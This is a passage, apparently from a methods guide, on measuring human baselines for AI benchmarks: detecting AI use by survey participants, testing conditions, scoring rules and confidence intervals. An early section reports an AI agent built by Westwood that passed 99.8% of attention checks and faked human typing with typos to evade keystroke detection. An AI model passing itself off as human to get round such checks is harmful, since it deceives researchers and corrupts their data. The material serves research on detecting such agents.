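Xu and Malkin found copy-and-paste records the most useful sign of AI use. They flagged anyone who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted text into every open-ended question. Suspected AI users switched browser tabs more often, but so did many other people. They did not finish faster, so short completion times are not a reliable sign. When participants were asked afterwards whether they had used AI, no one on Prolific admitted it, even those flagged for copying and pasting, while 38.8% on Mechanical Turk did.

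Attempts to prevent AI use had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants to promise not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it, compared with four of 50 without the request. The difference could be chance, but the request adds no expense. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use, but 29.4% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation.

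Different tools also catch different people. After their pilot, Rilla and colleagues added an instruction to include the word "hazelnut", written in white text on a white background so that software could read it but people couldn't see it. Sixteen participants, or 1.6%, included the word. reCAPTCHA, Google's bot-detection tool, had flagged only two of them as suspicious. Several other participants passed every check but still submitted identical nonsense.

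Most of these methods, like researchers' own instincts, depend on written answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 researchers had noticed AI use in their studies, and 63.6% of them cited writing style, the most common clue. But Sehgal and colleagues found that 52.6% of assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's optional detector for AI-written answers does not examine. The platform's payment system also does little to deter AI use. In the 60 cases where the instructions clearly banned AI and the researchers had decided whether to pay, every participant was paid.

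Attention checks can't fill this gap, because a participant who consults a chatbot may read every instruction carefully. They also don't stop AI agents. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. It typed its answers key by key, with plausible typos and corrections, so keystroke records might not reveal it either. This result doesn't show how many participants use agents, but Westwood distrusts the Prolific-funded estimate of under 1% because the company has a financial stake in the result and has not let outside researchers test its detector.

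Video attention checks may be harder for AI agents to pass. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test by Celebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed one, but only 17% of AI agents did. This gap may not last, since Westwood's agent could already transcribe a video's soundtrack and describe still images taken from it every three seconds.

For a baseline of five or ten people, supervising the evaluators is more practical than trying to detect cheating. Researchers can have them answer in a room without phones, which removes most of the opportunity to cheat but may limit the sample to students and other people nearby. To recruit more widely, researchers can hold live video sessions, as Rilla and colleagues suggest, or require participants to record their screens. Xu and Malkin regard screen recording as a last resort because it invades privacy. A screen recording also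 won't show a phone on the desk, so a live session with the camera on is safer for multiple-choice questions.

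## Testing conditions and how answers become one human score

The same people can get very different scores on the same items, depending on the testing conditions and on how researchers combine their answers. Few of the benchmark papers that Kang and colleagues checked describe those conditions.

### What has to match

People and models should get the same items, instructions, answer format and scoring. People rarely have time for a whole benchmark, so researchers usually test them on a sample. They should then score the model on the same sample, rather than quote its score on the full benchmark. If people and the model can't answer the same items, Cowley and colleagues recommend making the two sets as similar as possible in their main features.

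In ARC-AGI-3, players have to discover the rules of each game. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people and models received the same short prompt and list of available actions, and neither learned that the games came from ARC Prize. But people and models can still differ in background knowledge. When ARC Prize gave its earlier grid puzzles to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colour code, in which 3 stands for green, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training, as *ARC-AGI-3* argues.

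Human and model scores should be compared at the same number of attempts. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 Mechanical Turk workers on the 800 public puzzles of the original 2019 ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver must infer the rule and draw the output for a new input. Workers had three attempts and learned after each one whether they were right. On the public evaluation set, the harder half of the puzzles, they solved 47.8% at the first attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. The fair comparison for a model with a single attempt is 47.8%.

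### What cannot match exactly

The effort that people and models put into a question cannot be compared directly, because people's effort is measured in minutes and models' in tokens, the fragments of words they read and write. One of the systems that LeGris and colleagues compared with people had GPT-4o write about 8,000 candidate programs before it submitted its top answers. The system had no more attempts than the workers did, but it did far more trial and error before submitting.

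ARC-AGI-3 avoids part of this problem by counting actions, the moves a player makes in a game, so thinking between moves doesn't count against people or models. But staff asked people to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. Models instead have a limit on actions, set at five times the human median for each level.

Reports also commonly compare humans and models by cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of human testing at about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. The model's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each.

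Fatigue lowers people's scores but not a model's. Cowley and colleagues limited the number of trials per person and mixed easy trials with hard ones to keep participants from getting discouraged. They also recommend randomizing the order for each participant so that fatigue doesn't always affect the same items.

Memory is harder to equalise because a program can store an exact copy of an image, while people forget. Cowley and colleagues wanted to measure how well people learn from a few examples, not how much they remember, so they showed participants blurred versions of the earlier images while they classified new objects. They admit that a participant could simply have matched each new object to the blurred pictures.

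How a test handles a model's memory can affect its score even more. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it saved. It scored 98.6% with a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. The games and the human baseline did not change.

### Calculators, paper, web access and time limits

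Researchers can reasonably allow or forbid calculators, paper and web access, but they should report each choice because it changes what the human score measures. A calculator matters mostly on numerical questions. Paper lets people write down intermediate results instead of remembering them. With web access, the test measures what people can find rather than what they know. A search engine may also show an AI-written answer above its results.

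The simplest policy is to give people whatever the model has. ARC Prize also tried letting GPT-6 Astra run its own code, and the model wrote small programs for particular games, including a maze solver. The human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize describes the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. But if the question is whether a model can do an office worker's job, people should have the tools they would have at work, even if the model lacks some of them.

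A time limit lowers scores when people run out of time, but it can also give them a reason to quit early. In the ARC-AGI-3 sessions, people had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each game they solved. They played about nine games, at roughly ten minutes each, and the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes. Most people who failed had therefore stopped long before the limit, perhaps because they expected to earn more from an easier game. The researchers excluded a few participants who rushed through the games with little effort, but they may have missed less obvious cases. Allowing more time per game would probably have changed little, but offering fewer games per session might have raised the score. The time people took is therefore worth reporting along with the time limit.

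### The HumanVQA experiment

Kang and colleagues measured how much testing conditions matter in the HumanVQA experiment, which they completed in November 2026. They used 960 questions about images, 96 from each of ten benchmarks, and collected 35,136 answers from 153 people. Of these people, 100 took part in the main online study, 20 did the same tasks in a laboratory, and 33 were in an online follow-up.

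For the main study, the researchers cut every item to two options, the right answer and one wrong answer, so that guessing would score 50% on all ten benchmarks. Each participant answered 240 items. The image stayed on the screen either for 80 milliseconds, generally too short for the eyes to move, or until the participant chose to continue. The question appeared either only after the image or both before and after it. These choices gave four conditions, and different people answered a given item in each condition.

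| Condition | Time to view the image | Question appears | Online accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 milliseconds | Before and after | 68.7% |
| Free viewing | Unlimited | After the image | 75.8% |
| Guided search | Unlimited | Before and after | 81.0% |

Accuracy was 14 points higher in the easiest condition than in the hardest, and 24 points higher on one benchmark, RealWorldQA. When the question came after the image, unlimited viewing raised accuracy by 8.8 points over brief viewing. Reading the question first added another 5.2 points for people with unlimited viewing. For those who saw the image only briefly, it added 1.8 points, which could be due to chance.

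The researchers also gave the items to 20 models. Thirteen scored higher than people did in the glimpse condition, but only six scored higher than people did in guided search. The other seven of those thirteen are above or below "human performance" depending on how the researchers showed people the images. One of the seven, LLaVA-1.5-13B, scored 72.1%, five points above the human glimpse score and nine below the human guided-search score.

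Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard condition because it is closest to how researchers test models, but they do not regard it as the best that people can do. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs, participants scored only 60.6% in guided search, while the benchmark's own paper reports a human score of 98.95%. The comparison is rough because that paper used all the items with their original options, but extra options should have made the test harder. Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were too small to see at any of the sizes they used, and participants could not zoom in.

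The main online study also had a time limit, and the researchers rejected 33 people who started it but did not finish within 140 minutes. The people who remained may have been quicker than average, and the effect on accuracy is unknown.

The follow-up tested the answer format. New participants answered 192 of the items with their original options, four on average. Accuracy fell from 73.6% to 57.8% in guided search and from 59.2% to 41.1% in the glimpse condition. Most of that drop comes from having fewer lucky guesses. If a person knows the answer to a proportion *k* of the items and guesses blindly among *m* options on the rest, the expected score is

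*k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*

Solving for *k* suggests that people in guided search knew about 47% of the answers with two options and 44% with four. In the glimpse condition, the figures are 18% and 21%. The equation assumes blind guessing, whereas people can often rule out an option, but the estimates change little with the number of options.

A comparison can reverse if people and the model answer in different formats. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 83.5% on these items with two options and 66.3% with the original options. In both formats it was eight to ten points ahead of people in guided search. But if people had two options and the model had the original set, people would appear to be seven points ahead.

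### What carries over to text

Kang and colleagues tested only questions about images, so the 14-point difference is not an estimate for text questions. The calculation for guessing still applies to text, because it depends only on the number of answer options.

Some of the other choices have close counterparts in reading comprehension. Researchers decide whether people see the question before they read the passage, and whether the passage stays on the screen while they answer. Removing the passage makes the task partly a memory test for people, while the model still has the full text. The equivalent of guided search is to show the question and passage together until the person answers. This probably gives higher scores than hiding the passage, but measuring the difference would require a separate experiment. An 80-millisecond glimpse has no real counterpart in text benchmarks, though a strict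 time limit per question could have a similar effect. Screen size and zoom matter for text mainly when items include detailed tables or diagrams.

### Four ways to score a group

Suppose five people answer the same ten two-option questions. Four questions get five correct answers each, three get three each, two get two each, and the last gets none. The highest scorer answers eight questions correctly.

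| Scoring rule | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Individual mean | 66% | How well one such person does on average |
| Majority vote | 70% | How well five such people do by voting |
| Best individual | 80% | How well the top scorer did on this occasion |
| Solved by at least one person | 90% | How many items somebody in the group could solve |

The individual mean is the right default for a claim about typical people, but researchers can calculate it in more than one way. ARC Prize published the results of 342 plays of its 25 public games. Players completed the game in 145 plays, or 42%, but the average of the 25 games' completion rates is 45%. The difference comes mainly from one game that had 54 of the plays and a completion rate of 28%. If the model's score gives every item equal weight, the human score should too.

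The human score also depends on how missing answers are counted. In H-ARC, 242 of the 946 people who worked on the evaluation set left before finishing their puzzles, and the 64.2% average leaves out the puzzles they never did. The average would have been 55.9% if they had failed all of those puzzles and 68.9% if they had solved them all, though LeGris and colleagues think both extremes are unrealistic. Benchmarks usually mark a model's missing answer as wrong, so ignoring people's missing answers can favour people, especially if they leave because the questions are hard.

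### The arithmetic of majority voting

Suppose five people vote on a two-option item, each has a probability *p* of being right, and their errors are independent. The vote is right if at least three of them are, which has the probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

If five people answer independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the probabilities that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority vote is right about 84% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the vote is right about 32% of the time. Voting therefore raises the human score on items that most people get right and lowers it on items that most people get wrong.

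With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Suppose an item has four options, each person has a 40% chance of being right, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three. If ties are broken at random, the most common answer among five people is right about 51% of the time. This falls to 32% if all the wrong answers go to one tempting option.

Voting helps less when people make the same errors. If five people who are each right 70% of the time always give the same answer, their vote also scores 70%. Errors also overlap when some items mislead most people. Suppose each person has a 90% chance of being right on 60 items and a 40% chance on another 40. Their individual mean is still 70%, but the vote scores only about 72%, even if their errors on each item are independent. The errors of Dooskin's 15 practitioners overlapped so much that the group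 provided about as much information as 1.8 independent people.

HumanVQA has items of this kind. On 18 of them, all eleven of the stronger models that read the image and question together answered correctly, but at most half of the people in guided search did. Nine of the 18 come from V\*. If people can't make out a detail on the screen, asking more people is unlikely to help.

An even number of voters also produces ties. When Kang and colleagues compared people's errors with models' errors, they used a majority vote and counted ties as correct. Compared with counting ties as wrong, this adds 3.5 points to the group's score in guided search, where 34 of the 960 items were tied, and 7.9 points in the glimpse condition. It does not affect their headline accuracies, which are averages across individuals. An odd number of voters avoids ties on two-option items. It also costs less, since three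 independent voters are right exactly as often as four with random tie-breaking.

### Best individual and "solved by someone"

The best individual score rises with the number of people tested, even if they are all equally able. If everyone has a true accuracy of 70% on a 100-item test, the best of five people will score about 75% on average and the best of 50 about 80%. The extra points are luck, and the winner would probably lose them on new items. Short tests make this worse. Each H-ARC worker received only a few puzzles, usually five, and 33.8% of workers on the evaluation set solved every puzzle they tried, so the best individual score was 100%.

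ARC Prize had a similar problem when it used the second-best player on each level as its standard for efficiency. In at least one game, a lucky early choice could determine how few actions a player needed. ARC Prize now uses the median player among those who finished the level.

H-ARC also shows that the share of puzzles solved by at least one person can be far higher than the average individual score. Workers solved 64.2% of the evaluation puzzles on average, but 790 of the 800 puzzles in the two public sets were each solved by at least one person. No one who tried the other ten, five in each set, solved them. LeGris and colleagues distinguish performance, what a typical paid worker does in a given setting, from competence, whether people can solve the puzzle at all.

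This score depends heavily on how many people try each item, which is about ten in H-ARC. If each person has an independent 30% chance of solving an item, the chance that somebody solves it is 83% with five people and 97% with ten. The rule is useless for multiple-choice questions, because ten people clicking at random on four-option questions will together "solve" about 94% of them. It makes more sense for ARC, where nobody is likely to draw a correct grid by chance.

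ARC Prize describes the games in ARC-AGI-3, a more recent benchmark, as 100% solvable by people. This is partly a result of selection, because the foundation tested 414 candidate games for a benchmark of 135 and dropped or revised those that were too hard. The average completion rate on the 25 public games was 45%, and only six had a rate above 50%. All ten players completed one game, while only two of 14 completed another. The private games are harder, so their average is probably lower.

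These percentages are not directly comparable with a model's official ARC-AGI-3 score, which also depends on the number of actions. GPT-6 Astra, with the setup that preserved its reasoning, needed fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96% of levels. That median excludes everyone who failed to finish, so the model's lead does not come from an easy human baseline.

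## Computing a confidence interval from a handful of people

If five non-experts answer the same 100 items and score 62%, 70%, 74%, 78% and 86%, their average is 74%. Another five people would have averaged something different, and so would the same five on another 100 items. A confidence interval may therefore have to allow for participant variance, which comes from who took part, and item variance, which comes from which items they answered.

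The five people gave 500 answers between them, and it is easy to mistake that number for the sample size, which is five.

### Pooling the answers

The Wilson interval is a standard interval for a proportion:

(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the proportion of right answers, *n* is the number of answers, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If a researcher pools all 500 answers, *p* is 0.74, *n* is 500, and the interval runs from 70% to 78%.

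That would be reasonable if 500 different people had each answered one item. But the person who scored 86% was more likely to be right on any given item than the person who scored 62%. The Wilson intervals for their two scores, with *n* = 100 each, are 78% to 91% and 52% to 71%. These don't overlap, so the two people probably differ in ability and not just in luck.

If the spread among these five is typical, the pooled interval will contain the true average for such people only about two thirds of the time. Adding items makes this worse. With 10,000 items per person, the interval would shrink to 0.4 points on either side and contain the true average less than one time in ten. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern with language models that judge other models' answers. The usual 95% intervals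 became less reliable as the number of items grew, because adding items doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of judge.

### Where the Wilson interval works

The Wilson interval suits a single person or a single model answering unrelated questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared it with other methods on simulated data. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they generated 200 sets of answers at each test length (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy.

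The usual 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors on either side of the score, relies on the normal approximation, which treats the error in a score as following a bell curve. At 100 questions, it contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger on shorter tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also fell short of 95%. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals came close to 95% even on very short tests.

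The normal approximation fails most visibly when the score is near 0% or 100%. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, its estimated standard error is zero, so the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. The Bayesian alternative assumes that, before seeing the data, every accuracy is equally likely, and takes the middle 95% of a beta distribution whose parameters are the number of right answers plus one and the number of wrong answers plus one. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals each take a line or two of Python.

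However, neither method takes account of who gave the answers. A Wilson interval on 500 pooled answers treats them as independent, which is the wrong assumption when a handful of people gave them all.

### The t interval over people

A better approach is to reduce each person to one score and treat the five scores as the data. The t interval is

*x̄* ± *t* × *s*/√*k*

where *x̄* is the average of the people's scores, *s* is their standard deviation, *k* is the number of people, and *t* is a multiplier that depends on *k*. (Statistical tables list it under *k* − 1 degrees of freedom.)

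In the example, the scores differ from the average by −12, −4, 0, 4 and 12 points. The squares of these differences add up to 320. Dividing by *k* − 1 = 4 gives 80, and the square root is a standard deviation of 8.9 points. Dividing that by √5 gives a standard error of 4.0 points. For five people *t* is 2.776, so the interval extends 11.1 points on either side of the average, from 63% to 85%. This interval is almost three times as wide as the pooled one.

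The multiplier is larger than 1.96 because five scores also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If people's scores follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 5 to 26 points. The table shows the margin on either side of the average for different numbers of people, assuming the same standard deviation as in the example.

| People | *t* multiplier | Margin using *t* | Margin using 1.96 |
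|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.303 | ±22.2 points | ±10.1 points |
| 5 | 2.776 | ±11.1 points | ±7.8 points |
| 9 | 2.306 | ±6.9 points | ±5.8 points |
| 30 | 2.045 | ±3.3 points | ±3.2 points |

Increasing the sample from three people to five cuts the margin of error in half, and increasing it from three to nine cuts it by more than two thirds. By 30 people, the choice of multiplier hardly matters.

Published baselines don't always use *t*. For *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that asks models to predict an individual's opinions, 13 people answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. Their answers matched 84.84% of the time, with a standard deviation of 8.90 points. The reported interval of 80.00% to 89.68% is consistent with a multiplier of 1.96. With 13 people, the *t* interval would be only slightly wider, at 79.5% to 90.2%.

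With one person, *k* − 1 is zero and no t interval exists. The human baseline for *ConfidenceBench* (2026) is a single volunteer who answered 200 questions at a minute each. A Wilson interval could show how accurately the test measured that volunteer, but not how much another volunteer's score might differ. Similarly, one panel of five people produces only one majority-vote score, so estimating how panels vary requires several panels or a larger pool from which to draw them.

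Bowyer and colleagues are sceptical of t intervals for small evaluations. When they used them to compare two models on a few right-or-wrong answers, the intervals were too wide to be useful. Their objection applies less to the five-person example, because each data point is a score based on 100 answers and such scores plausibly follow a rough bell curve. It applies more when everyone scores close to 100%, because the scores bunch together near the maximum and the interval may extend above 100%.

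### Why bootstrapping five people is not enough

Researchers often use a bootstrap because it seems to avoid assumptions. In the example, the bootstrap draws five people at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and averages their scores. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the averages. This gives an interval from about 67% to 81%, much narrower than the t interval.

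*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) explains why bootstrap intervals from a handful of people are too narrow. With *k* people, the bootstrap understates the standard error by a factor of √((*k* − 1)/*k*), or 0.894 for five people, and makes no allowance for the uncertainty in the estimated spread. With five normally distributed observations, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval misses the true value about 7.7% of the time on each side instead of 2.5%, so its actual coverage is about 85%. With ten observations, coverage is about 90%. Drawing more resamples doesn't help, because they all come from the same few people.

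*How Reliable Are Large Language Models for Soil Organic Carbon Assessment?* (2026) corrected for the understated standard error by multiplying the bootstrap's deviations by √(*n*/(*n* − 1)), where *n* was 10 or 20 repeated answers. With five people, this widens the interval by only 12%, but it needs to be about 58% wider. Hesterberg's fuller correction uses more extreme percentiles, which for five observations are the 0.1st and 99.9th instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th. In the example, this gives an interval of about 64% to 84%. For a simple average, the t interval is easier to use.

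### Clustered standard errors

Not every baseline reduces neatly to one score per person. A clustered standard error keeps the individual answers but allows for the fact that answers in the same group, or cluster, tend to be right or wrong together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for benchmarks with several questions about the same passage. His formula is equivalent to

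SE = (1/*n*) × √(Σ *D*²)

where *n* is the total number of answers. For each cluster, *D* is the sum of the differences between its answers, scored 1 or 0, and the overall average. The symbol Σ means that the squares of *D* are added up over all the clusters.

On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for clustering roughly tripled a model's standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. The standard error grew by a factor of 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics question in several languages, but by only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. In human baselines on tests like these, answers are clustered by person as well as by passage.

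In the example, each person is a cluster. Someone who got 62 items right when the average was 74 has a *D* of −12. The squares of *D* again add up to 320, so the standard error is √320/500 = 0.036, or 3.6 points. That is nearly double the 2.0 points from pooling the answers.

The clustered standard error is 0.894 times the 4.0 points used in the t interval, the same ratio as for the bootstrap. A margin of 1.96 clustered standard errors gives an interval of 67% to 81%. Clustered standard errors need many clusters. Bowyer and colleagues simulated between 2 and 60 clusters of five questions each. With few clusters, both the ordinary and clustered formulas produced intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for clustering did well at every number of clusters.

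### Effective sample size

Another way to express the same problem is to ask how many independent answers one person's answers are worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of answers from one person, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between two answers by the same person. The *n* answers count as *n* independent answers if *ρ* is 0 and as a single answer if *ρ* is 1.

In the example, *ρ* is only about 0.03, because getting one item right barely predicts whether the same person will get another right. But because each person gave 100 answers, even this small correlation makes those answers equivalent to only 100/(1 + 99 × 0.0316), or about 24, independent ones. All 500 answers are equivalent to about 121.

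The formula also works when several people answer one item, with *n* as the number of people and *ρ* as the correlation between their answers. For the 15 A/B-test practitioners, whose votes carried about as much information as two independent votes, *ρ* is roughly 0.5.

Putting the effective sample size of 121 into the Wilson formula gives about 66% to 81%. This is much better than the pooled interval but still too narrow, because *ρ* is estimated from only five people. A more cautious shortcut is to count only the clusters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) did this for 670 model responses to 52 prompts, computing a Wilson interval with *n* = 52 because the individual judgements were no longer available. With five people, the same shortcut would give an interval as wide as 33% to 94%, because it treats each person's 100 answers as a single answer. When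 the five scores are available, the t interval makes much better use of them.

### Adding item variance

The interval from 63% to 85% estimates how people like these would do, on average, on these 100 items. It treats the items as fixed, which suits a claim about what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the benchmark. A claim about how well people can do this kind of task is about generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions, so its interval also has to account for item variance.

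When *k* people all answer the same *m* items, the squared standard error has three parts:

SE² = *σ*²(people)/*k* + *σ*²(items)/*m* + *σ*²(rest)/(*km*)

The first *σ* is the standard deviation of people's true accuracies. The second is the standard deviation of the items' difficulty, measured as the share of such people who would get each item right. The third covers all other variation, including lucky guesses and items that suit one person better than another. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) derives a more general version for tables with missing answers.

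More items can't replace more people. If the same five people answered an unlimited number of items, only the first part of the formula would remain, and the t interval in the example would shrink only from 11 points on either side to about 10.

Researchers can't estimate how much the items vary in difficulty from the five scores alone; they need to know who got which item right. Suppose the items' difficulty has a standard deviation of 20 points. The item part of the squared standard error is then 20²/100 = 4. The other two parts add up to 4.0² = 16, the square of the standard error from the t interval. The total is 20, so the standard error rises from 4.0 to 4.5 points. With the multiplier for five people kept, which is a cautious choice, the interval becomes 62% to 86%. Item variance matters little here because there are 100 items and only five people.

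Researchers shouldn't estimate item difficulty directly from the share of the five people who got each item right. With so few answers per item, luck makes the items look more varied in difficulty than they are. In the example, the observed shares would have a standard deviation of about 26 points instead of the true 20.

### Two-way bootstraps and mixed models

A two-way bootstrap resamples people and items separately, then keeps the chosen people's answers to the chosen items. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains that if one person is drawn twice and one item three times, that person's answer to that item counts six times. No bootstrap is exact for such data. Owen shows that in large tables the two-way version slightly overstates the variance, which is usually tolerable. In the five-person example, a naive bootstrap that resamples individual answers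 understates the variance due to people by a factor of more than 100.

But five people are too few for Owen's large-table result to apply. In the example, the two-way bootstrap would give a standard error of about 4.7 points and an interval from about 65% to 83%, which is narrower than the t interval even though it includes an extra source of uncertainty. Multiplying the bootstrap standard error by 2.776 would be better, and gives an interval from about 61% to 87%.

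A mixed model estimates both the spread among people and the spread among items. For right-or-wrong answers, it usually models the log-odds of a right answer as an overall level plus one term for the person and one for the item. This handles missing answers well and keeps estimates between 0% and 100%. In NIST's full report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. The report used results from 22 language models, however, and with only five people, a mixed model has as little information about the spread among people as the t interval does.

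Reports should say which sources of variation each interval covers. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) resampled both observers and scenes for its main results, and labelled another set of intervals as covering observers only. *EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark about what people in first-person videos are trying to do. Three people scored 70.7 on 320 video steps, 16.9 points above the best model tested on the same steps, with a 95% interval for the lead of 13.8 to 20.0. The paper's stated method resamples the videos but not the people. If the three people's scores had a standard deviation of seven points, a t interval for their average would extend about 17 points either way, which is about the size of the lead.

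### What no interval covers

All these formulas assume that the participants are a random sample of the people the score is supposed to represent, and nothing in the resulting interval would show that all five were graduates.

A confidence interval also doesn't show whether people made little effort. Suppose people like those in the example would average 74% if they tried, but poor pay makes them careless and lowers each of their scores by eight points. Five such people might produce an interval from 55% to 77%, which contains 74% only because it is so wide. With 500 careless people, the interval would be about 65% to 67%, which is more precise but more misleading because it excludes 74%.

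Dropout can also bias a score. More than 120 people took part in the *HugAgent* study, and Li and colleagues kept 54 after quality checks. Only 18 of those came back for the second session, and 13 remained after a further check. People who return and pass every check may well give more consistent answers than those who don't, and the interval around 84.84% does not account for this.

Readers also can't infer how experts would do from an interval around a non-expert score. *Don't Think Twice!* (2025) discusses a baseline of three non-experts on CLIMATEX, a test about how confident climate scientists are in various statements. The paper warns that the baseline may be biased, because the researchers collected it while still finalising the test. It adds that nobody knows how experts would do, and that even they might not do well.

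### More people or more items

With a fixed budget, researchers should spend on reducing the largest part of the squared standard error. In Messing's results for a set of safety ratings, the choice of AI judge accounted for the largest share of the variance, so extra judges were more useful than extra items. But items accounted for about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with a fixed answer key, so it made sense to add items first. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find out which part is largest. A pilot with five people will give only a rough answer, since its estimate of the spread among people could easily be off by a factor of two.

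The best design often has each person answer only some of the items. The table compares ways of collecting 500 answers, using the figures from the example. People's true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 8.1 points, slightly less than the observed 8.9, because some of that spread is due to chance. Items again have a standard deviation of 20 points. The margins of error include both participant and item variance.

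| Design | Answers per item | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people answer the same 100 items | 5 | 4.5 points | ±12.4 points |
| 10 people answer the same 50 items | 10 | 4.2 points | ±9.5 points |
| 20 people answer 25 items each, out of 100 | 5 | 3.2 points | ±6.7 points |
| 100 people answer 5 items each, out of 100 | 5 | 2.8 points | ±5.5 points |

Spreading the same number of answers over 20 people instead of five nearly halves the margin of error, but going from 20 to 100 helps much less. When people answer different items, their raw scores depend partly on which items they got, so researchers should collect the same number of answers for every item and analyse the results with a mixed model.

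Some studies of subjective ratings favour collecting many more answers per item, but the extra answers are less valuable for a benchmark with an answer key. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated comparisons of two models against human ratings of offensive or toxic posts. They found that even five to ten ratings per item were often too few, and that collecting up to 100 ratings on each of fewer items could be a better use of a fixed budget. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took account of raters' behaviour across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 on one dataset and from 40 to 100 on another. These ratings have no single right answer, and the aim is to measure how opinion is divided on each item, whereas a benchmark with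 an answer key needs only the average score.

Preparation limits how far researchers can spread the work. If each person first does 30 practice examples, as in SuperGLUE, five people who each answer 100 items cost the equivalent of 650 answers. Twenty people would use up 600 of those on practice alone. If *f* is the cost of preparing one person, measured in answers, the best number of answers per person is roughly

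√*f* × *σ*(rest)/*σ*(people)

In the example, *σ*(rest) is about 38 points, so the formula gives √30 × 38/8.1, or about 26 answers per person. For nearly the same cost as the original five people, a researcher could train 12 and have each answer 24 items, for a total of three answers on each of 96 items. The margin would fall from about 12 points to about 8, even though the study would collect 288 answers instead of 500.

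## Comparing the human score with a model's score

The confidence interval around a model's score usually reflects different sources of random variation than the interval around a human score, so comparing the intervals by eye can be misleading. A better method is to calculate an interval for the difference between the scores.

### What a model's interval covers

Suppose a model answers the same 100 items as the five people who averaged 74%, and gets 84 right. The Wilson interval for its score, 76% to 90%, reflects item variance, because the model would have scored slightly differently on another 100 items. The t interval for the people's average, 63% to 85%, reflects participant variance instead.

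A claim about one particular model involves no participant variance, but many models pick their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently the next time. Miller therefore splits the squared standard error of a model's score into two parts:

SE² = (variance between items + average variance of repeated answers to one item) / *n*

Asking the model each question several times and averaging the results reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in its answers. In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, six cut it by a little over half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Ten runs of one model, like ten attempts at the same test by one person, provide no information about how other models or people would do.

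Researchers can also remove the randomness in a model's answers by setting its temperature to zero, as *DiagnosticIQ* does. Miller advises against doing this just to get a narrower confidence interval, because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between items.

A model's confidence interval can also be too narrow, for the same reason as a pooled human one. The 5,180 main questions in *DiagnosticIQ* come from only 118 expert-written rules, and a model that answers one question about a rule correctly tends to get the others right too. *DiagnosticIQ* estimates that the questions carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. Intervals calculated with rules as the unit were 3.2 times as wide as the Wilson intervals based on individual questions.

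### Why overlap is a poor test

Two scores can differ significantly even if their 95% confidence intervals overlap. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists the idea that overlap means no significant difference as a common false belief about confidence intervals. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, explains that a test would find a significant difference if the intervals don't overlap, but may also find one if they do.

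The reason is that the errors in two independent scores partly cancel. The standard error of the difference is

SE(difference) = √(SE²(model) + SE²(people))

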